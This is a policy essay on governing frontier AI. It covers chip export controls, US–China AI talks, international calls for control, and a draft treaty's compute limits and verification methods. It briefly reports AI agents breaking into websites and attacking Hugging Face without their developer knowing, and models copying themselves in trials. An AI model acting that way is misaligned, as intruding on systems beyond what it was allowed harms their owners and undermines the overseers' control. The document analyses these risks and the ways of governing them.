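Nobody can recall published weights. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer can't see how they use the model. A legal waiting period or a coordinated pause would not affect copies people had already downloaded. But open models let researchers outside the large companies study how such systems work, and make it harder for a few developers to control the technology.

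A government could require tests before developers publish a model's weights and forbid the release of models above some level of danger, or it could let security teams use a model for a few months before everyone else. But many leading open models come from Chinese developers, so American rules would not reach them directly. Chip controls might affect those developers by making their next models harder to train. The Chinese government could do much more if it came to see publication as a risk to itself.

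### Whether denial buys useful time

Better algorithms gradually weaken chip controls. In the table above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips is 27 months behind. If self-improvement made algorithms advance five times as fast and the follower learned of every advance, that delay would shrink to about five months. Defenders of the controls can reply that the leader would keep its best methods secret, and that the follower would have fewer chips for experiments and could run fewer copies of any AI researcher, even a stolen one. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on secrecy, and developers are not yet secure against a determined state.

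Huang argues that a ban on sales would push China to build its own chip industry, and that Chinese companies that buy American chips will come to depend on them (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Nvidia would profit from such sales, but The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* also calls his argument the strongest one against the bills, because a ban would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips.

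Amodei thinks the opposite, that sales would boost China's chip industry. Huang's view is also hard to square with Beijing's decision in 2026 to hold back H200s that Washington had allowed Chinese companies to buy. China seems determined to avoid dependence whatever the US permits. The MATCH Act would further weaken Huang's argument, since Huawei can't make full use of a protected market if its suppliers lack the machines to produce advanced chips in quantity. But the Act would work only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperated or gave in to pressure.

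The controls do seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate their difficulties. It quotes a Chinese analyst who expects existing Nvidia chips to sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. He sees a greater problem in training the next generation of large models, which requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months.

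A longer lead may also be dangerous. The leader might use it to go faster, and rivals who feared never catching up might take more risks or retaliate. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead makes the winner safer because it can take more precautions without losing the race. That result depends on the leader actually taking those precautions, which none of the three bills requires.

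Amodei would combine the controls with his proposed legal waiting period. If 90-day waits delayed American developers by about 180 days over six generations, controls that added six months to their lead would make up for it. Mowshowitz supports the bills and thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei believes, in the sense that a Chinese developer that caught up might not push the frontier much further.

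None of this affects competition within the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all buy the best chips, and they are probably only a few months apart. If one of them started a self-improvement loop, export controls would not delay the other two.

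## US–China talks and the call for an international institution

The United States can restrict chip sales to China without China's agreement, but a limit on self-improving AI would bind both countries only if both governments accepted it. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither had agreed to stop or slow any AI work.

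### Two accounts of the September summit

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first round took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (The Biden administration had held AI talks of its own with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024.)

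Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the US list, a White House fact sheet. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
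|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Choice of words | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

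Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI as a whole. The difference from its usual meaning probably has little effect on the talks, but it would matter in a binding text, because a government could argue that a rule about superintelligence did not cover the coding agents of 2026.

Both accounts leave out what counts as an incident, which officials would answer and when the channel must be working. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

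### What followed in November

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a speech about the dialogue, which he leads on the American side. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also indicated that the governments were still setting up the warning channel.

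Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations, which would exclude many decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts.

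The next round of the dialogue was to take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the same two officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, led its first round. This gives it senior attention, but either side could easily cancel a round to protest about something else. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

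### What a warning channel could do

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help when AI agents get into systems they should not. OpenAI's agents have already broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If one country's agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, LaRoche does not see how its government could assure the other government that this was not a deliberate attack.

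If an American company's agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. Beijing would have less reason to strike back if Washington called, named the company and explained how it was shutting the agents down. But American officials can pass on only what they know, and in July even OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. The channel would therefore work much better if developers had to monitor their agents closely and report incidents within hours. Beijing would also want evidence, because an intelligence service could blame a deliberate attack on runaway agents.

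Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, wants to know whether an "incident" could be a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. The start of a self-improvement loop would probably not count under any of these definitions, because nothing has gone wrong if a company's AI begins to design its own successor as the company intended. A government that reported it would also tell its rival how far ahead the company was.

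### The Call for Control

While the two largest AI powers dealt with each other, a group of smaller ones asked for a new institution. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published on 21 September. It has three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
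2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

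Press reports differ on how many countries signed. On 21 September the official page listed 22 people: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries could still add their names.

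The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But President Emmanuel Macron of France argued for stronger controls at the United Nations that week (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

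The third request is the most ambitious, but it falls far short of a limit. States would first explore whether to create the institution. If created, it could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the Call specifies no thresholds and does not give the institution power to order a halt. If the next developer is four months behind, the institution would have four months to learn of the result, bring governments together and persuade them to act. The UN General Assembly could set up such a body by a vote, but its resolutions do not generally bind states. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

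The first request asks for tests before deployment, which normally means before a company offers a model to customers. A model that the company used only for its own research might not be covered, and this gap matters even more for self-improvement. The Call also does not openly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

The signatories have some influence. The Netherlands can restrict sales of ASML's chip-making machines, and the European Union is a large market for AI products. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a halt to recursive self-improvement and wants every country to shut out companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. Losing European customers would hurt an American developer, though it could still use its best model for its own research.

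### Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He was relying on advice from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute thinks it is possible, but not certain, that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's ability to oversee it (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). It also sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

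Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
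- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Taken literally, the first guardrail would forbid full RSI until someone could show that people would stay in control, which the institute says nobody can yet do. If it is only a statement of principle, it would not require any company to change its plans. Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, which may clarify the guardrail's meaning.

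The G20 is in some ways a better place for this than a coalition of the willing, because the United States, China, France, Japan and India all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block or weaken the compact, and its declarations are not legally binding. The date is also late for someone who believes the world is already at a tipping point, because a year is three times as long as a four-month catch-up interval.

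Britain can offer technical help in the meantime. Burnham is opening the British institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year.

### The red line from Beijing

Scientists from China and the West had proposed a more definite rule two and a half years earlier. In March 2024 they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers. The signatories of the resulting statement included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of computing's Turing Award. One of the statement's red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counted as improvement. Other red lines concerned seeking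 power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out harmful cyberattacks and deceiving developers.

Because the statement requires people to assist as well as approve, it forbids full RSI even when the developer wants it. If approval alone were enough, a manager could approve a project once and let the AI design its successor over the next three months. Anthropic's rating of its own research suggests that the company still meets the assistance requirement, because a person oversees the tasks that Claude leads. But the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough.

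No government is known to have made the red line binding. The scientists again asked for verifiable red lines at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. That September, more than 200 prominent people signed a separate appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In early December there was no sign that governments would do so.

AI systems may have crossed part of the line already. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and told them to copy themselves, so this was far from an escape, but a ban on being *able* to self-copy would still cover it. No government had to respond, because the line was only a recommendation from scientists.

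### From a hotline to a binding limit

The agreements and proposals of 2026 differ mostly in what they would require of a developer that is ahead.

| | Hotline | Declaration | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a state promise? | To warn the other side and answer its calls | To pursue a shared aim | To prevent specified work on its territory |
| When does it apply? | After an incident | At all times, in general terms | When a developer reaches a defined threshold |
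| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Inspectors, or technical means that the parties have agreed on |
| What must the developer stop? | Nothing | Nothing | The specified work |
| Example from 2026 | The US–China incident channel | The Call for Control | None in force |

Suppose a Chinese company lets its AI start designing successors in March and loses control of one of them in May. If the two countries had only a hotline, the US government might learn of the loss of control in May. If China had also signed a declaration on human control, other governments could complain in March, but China could answer that the company's managers had approved the work. Under a binding limit, China would have to stop the work in March and let others confirm that it had.

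The weaker measures can still prepare for a limit. If American and Chinese experts compare how they test models, they may start to measure the same abilities in the same way, which any threshold would need in order to work across both countries. A record of honest calls about small incidents would also give each government some reason to believe the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, supposes that Trump feels able to approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead. But Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

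### Would either government accept a limit?

On one view, neither government will accept a limit while it thinks it might win. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent says that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claim Washington asked for talks because it fears losing its lead. Chan gives the opposite explanation, but on both accounts the reason for the talks is the race rather than the danger.

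The other view is that both countries lose if people lose control of AI, whichever company built it. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. The understanding on military decisions fits this view, since no government wants its weapons to start a war by themselves. But Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept a limit. A country that is behind gains from any rule that holds back the one ahead, and Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

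A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a disaster at −100 and a limit that both sides keep at 0. If *r* is the risk that the race ends in disaster and *p* is the government's chance of winning if it does not, racing is worth

(1 − *r*) × (20*p* − 10) − 100*r*.

The government should prefer the limit when this is below zero. But if the rival cheats, it wins the race and may still cause the disaster. At a 10% risk, that outcome is worth −19 to the government that kept its word.

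| Government's chance of winning | It prefers a limit that both keep if the risk of disaster is above | At a 10% risk, it accepts the limit if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 53% |
| 70% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 15% |

These values are invented, and a government that thought losing to its rival was nearly as bad as a disaster would get very different results. But with these values, the hope of winning is not enough to explain a refusal. If the risk of disaster is 10%, even a government certain to win should prefer a limit that both sides keep. The two governments also cannot both have a 90% chance of winning, so if each refuses because it expects to win, at least one of them is mistaken.

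A refusal makes more sense if a government thinks the risk is close to zero, as Trump seems to when he calls AI destroying humanity a hoax. New evidence of danger might change that view. A refusal also makes sense if the government expects its rival to cheat, and warnings about danger would not address that worry. A government that was 90% sure of winning would need to be at least 85% sure that the other side was complying. That would take far more intrusive checks than any the two countries have discussed in public.

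## A draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with checks this intrusive. Four researchers at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, published it in November 2025. It sets out the inspections, registers and penalties that a binding limit would need. The treaty would be a collective pivotal act, halting progress in general AI until researchers know how to continue safely, which may take decades.

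Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky's view that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, but they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the draft regulates the large training runs, chips and research that lead up to it. The draft treats any AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

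### Two governments in charge

Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

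With only two members, the Council could adapt the rules quickly. Each of the two would also do its own verification and receive everything the Technical Body learns, since neither is likely to rely solely on an international agency's findings about the other. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

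Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments, but these would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 instead. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and a majority can order an inspection. That might attract more countries, but the United States and China could both be outvoted.

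### The training limits

| Total computing power | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, under monitoring and with permitted methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is 20 times the treaty's upper limit. The leading models of 2026 were trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the limit. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The treaty would therefore stop companies from repeating training runs they finished years ago, as well as from attempting larger ones.

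Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the limit so low. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model in future than it does now. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for safe purposes, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

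People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore restricts only how much more they may be trained.

### Registering and concentrating chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip. Any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or joined by a fast network, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

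Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. They would update it at least every 90 days and announce each transfer two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Owners would retain ownership of their chips, but owners of small clusters would have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

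Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The table shows how long a training run takes on clusters of different sizes. Scher and colleagues give the registration dates and the times for 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other times follow from these.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (the limit) | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 10²⁷ (leading models of 2026) | Registered by |
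|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 40 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 117 days | 6.4 years | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 234 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 23 days | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 2.3 days | 117 days | Day 1 |

A group with 16 unregistered chips would need two years to reach the upper limit, which makes cheating on that scale unattractive. The limit on further training is easier to break, because the same chips could reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. A small laboratory could download a strong open-weight model and illegally train it further with too few chips to require registration.

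The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16, but Scher and colleagues expect finding those between 16 and 100 to take up to two years.

### How inspectors would check

Another MIRI *Summary* (2026) explains that to verify a limit on AI, governments need to know where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. The draft treaty combines several verification methods.

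1. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can spot large ones by their cooling equipment, waste heat and power lines. Inspectors would visit other sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to make sure that nobody had secretly filled them with chips.
2. **Count the chips.** Officials would compare manufacturers' and distributors' sales records with the register and look for buyers whose chips are missing from it.
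3. **Check what the chips do.** Operators would declare their work. Inspectors would watch the site, measure its use of power and repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same results.
4. **Visit suspicious places.** If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours.
5. **Ask people.** Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, interview technicians and researchers, and use their intelligence services.

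The third step is the most technical. Suppose the operator of a data centre declares that its chips spent a day answering customers' questions and used 40% of their capacity. Inspectors repeat a random sample of that work on computers both governments trust, and the results match. But the power meters show that the chips ran at about 60% of capacity. About a third of the work is therefore missing from the declaration, and the operator has to explain it.

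Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by requiring slow cables between chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one, so a company with slow cables could still serve customers but could not train new models. This reasoning applies to 2025 training methods, and developers might find ways around the limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these methods would work against a state determined to cheat. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each could reveal a violation by itself if fully developed, but only the three that rely on people are close to ready.

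| Method | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data, sales records | Where large sites are and who bought chips | Available, but weak for small clusters |
| Resident inspectors, cameras, seals | What happens at declared sites | Nuclear inspectors already use them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available, but dependent on people's honesty and courage |
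| Power sensors and repeated work | Whether declarations add up | Needs tamper-proof devices and tests for disguised code |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Needs suitable devices and computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has done | Simple versions exist; Scher and colleagues expect ones that resist a state to take two to five years |

Until the technical methods mature, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors inside the data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule is crude but reliable, and it gives companies a reason to pay for better methods.

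Inspectors from a rival country might also steal secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studied several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, an ideal scheme would prove that a state was keeping the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks new tools could make such a scheme possible.

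Undeclared chips are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight plans for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, including plans from MIRI, Baker's team and Harack's team. They conclude that controlling declared chips and tracking new ones would remain feasible even if the limits became much stricter, but that finding hidden chips would not.

They cite Epoch's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from public sources. Epoch identified the owners of 15.7 million, and attributed 1.1 million of the others to China in general and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It found the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Governments could do better, because they can demand sales records and Epoch looked only for large sites. But satellites can reliably detect only sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents,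 and the draft's limit is 16. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about future methods, but they considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their optimism doesn't extend to clusters that small.

### One hidden cluster

Suppose a company in a member state keeps 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse. The chips draw about 0.7 megawatts, or perhaps 1 megawatt with cooling, which is a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

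The sales records are a better source. They show that a distributor sold the company 1,000 chips, which the company claims it threw away. Since it has no certificate of destruction, the chips still count as working, and the authorities can search the warehouse. If the company bought from smugglers, there may be no record. In that case, the best hope is that a technician frightened by the project contacts the Technical Body.

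Another member state complains. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council orders a challenge inspection, and inspectors enter the warehouse within another 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the building and search vehicles that leave it. The inspectors find racks of chips inside, so the Council can have the hardware taken away, demand closer monitoring of the country or call for sanctions.

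This takes about a week from the first complaint, and the company needs only 12 days of training to exceed the upper limit. It could easily finish before anyone noticed, but the resulting model would be well below GPT-4 in scale. The company would need 32 years to match the training runs of 2026 with current methods. The low limits therefore give inspectors a wide margin for error, as long as methods do not improve much.

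The outcome is different if the Chinese or American government owns the warehouse. Challenge inspections need the Council's consensus, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto would look like an admission of guilt, and the other government could respond with sanctions or force, but it would have to rely on its own intelligence. The companion version would remove the veto by letting a majority vote decide, though a great power could still keep the inspectors out. The inspection system is therefore weakest between China and the United States, where mutual trust matters most.

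### Restricting research

Better algorithms would weaken the limits on computing power just as they weaken chip controls. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 10²⁷ FLOP run from 2026 after a little over six years. If self-improving AI made algorithms advance five times as fast, this would take about 15 months.

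To offer the same protection, the limit on unregistered chips would also have to keep falling, from 16 H100s to five after a year and one after two and a half years. Enforcing it would soon mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. The computing power needed can also drop suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

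For these reasons the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or lower the computing power it needs
- methods for training a model on chips in many places, or for avoiding the limits in other ways
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips, which would also be easier to hide because they use less power

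A division of the Technical Body would decide which research topics to ban and which to allow only under supervision. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the two from MIRI would monitor researchers' employment.

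Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could keep in touch with that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. The drafters admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The ban on certain research is the weakest part of the draft treaty. Research is harder to control than chips because a researcher can memorise an idea and take it abroad. It is also hard to define which research to ban, just as it is hard to define which safety work to exempt from Amodei's waiting period. For example, a way to train a medical model on fewer scans might also help general models learn from less data. A precise list of forbidden methods would show a secret project which methods to pursue,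 but a vague list would deter people from harmless work.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend the treaty's restrictions only on the grounds that they are necessary. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against the magazine The Progressive that might have decided the question. The comparison is also limited because someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone with a good enough algorithm might need only computers that anyone can buy.

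In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also suggest gentler measures, such as paying former AI developers to do safer work. An international centre did this for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

Advances in AI have made the draft treaty's research ban harder to enforce since it was written. According to the draft, existing models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. Anthropic now rates Claude as leading a quarter of its AI research. Under the draft, a company could keep such a model and run thousands of copies in a declared data centre. If some of them worked on forbidden algorithms, there would be no large training run to detect and few researchers to interview.

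Inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than measuring power. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring might become impossible if AI kept advancing. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict the use of the strongest existing models too.

### Enforcing the halt without every country

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want the halt to apply everywhere, although they do not expect every country to sign.

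In a separate post, MIRI argues that a coalition could impose the halt on countries that stay out. Its members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent computing power from members, but only under monitoring. Citizens of member states who helped a forbidden project abroad could face arrest. Countries that joined would get chips for approved uses and help with the costs. Those that stayed out would face trade barriers, and sabotage if they tried to build superintelligence.

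The concentrated chip supply chain supports this argument. If China and the few countries that control that supply chain cooperated, no outsider could make comparable chips for years.

But a coalition that controlled 99% of the world's existing chips could still face an outsider able to train a model as large as today's best. Epoch counted 20.2 million chips, and 1% of that is about 200,000. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers alone have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

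MIRI answers that a cluster this large would be easy to find, and that the coalition could then pressure its owner or destroy the cluster. That is true of a single site, but less so of 200 smaller ones. MIRI also insists that every country with very many chips must join. So its argument works for most states, which have few advanced chips, but the coalition would have to persuade or coerce the others. The plan would fail without China, which is building its own chip industry.

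MIRI also concedes that companies in member states would lobby against rules that their foreign competitors escaped, and that a few experts could greatly help a country outside the coalition by moving there. That country's research could slowly reduce the number of chips anyone needs to build advanced AI, though MIRI thinks this would take many years if the country had little computing power. That is plausible, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

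### The risk of war

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or in an emergency, any member could use force against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. The draft mentions cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. It would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the attack afterwards.

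An attack on a data centre could start a war, especially if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves against superintelligence whether or not a treaty allows it. They cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. They argue that clear rules would warn everyone in advance and give governments inspections and deadlines to try before attacking.

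Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise. Even a member might not keep it after foreign missiles had hit its largest data centre, particularly if it denied breaking the rules. The examples are also less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The treaty might make force less likely by providing alternatives, but states can threaten sabotage without a treaty, and the draft would add a legal justification for attacks on countries that never agreed to it.

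### Lost benefits and a halt without an end

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. They argue that people could keep today's AI services and developers could still build specialised systems, for example to find new drugs. This would preserve many of the benefits, but not those that depend on better general models. Whether a halt is worth these losses depends mostly on the size of the risk. At 10% they have a strong case, but someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably refuse a halt.

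The halt could also last for ever. The treaty has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the restrictions. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions:

- Alignment researchers have solved hard problems for years, and experts agree that their methods will work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- The world can monitor a single, cautious AI project.

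Governments might add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as plans for mass unemployment. All of the conditions leave room for disagreement, and amendments need the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought the danger had passed. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but it could not overrule the Council.

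Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can shorten later. The researchers think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some developers hope to save time by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that an AI capable enough to solve the problem may not be trustworthy, and a weaker, safer one may not solve it. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on AI for this research, but it doesn't justify making the halt so hard to end. However, if the halt lapsed unless both governments renewed it, either of them could end it alone.

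A government that wanted to leave sooner would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Either great power seems very unlikely to do so. The drafters mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres, but they left these out of the draft.

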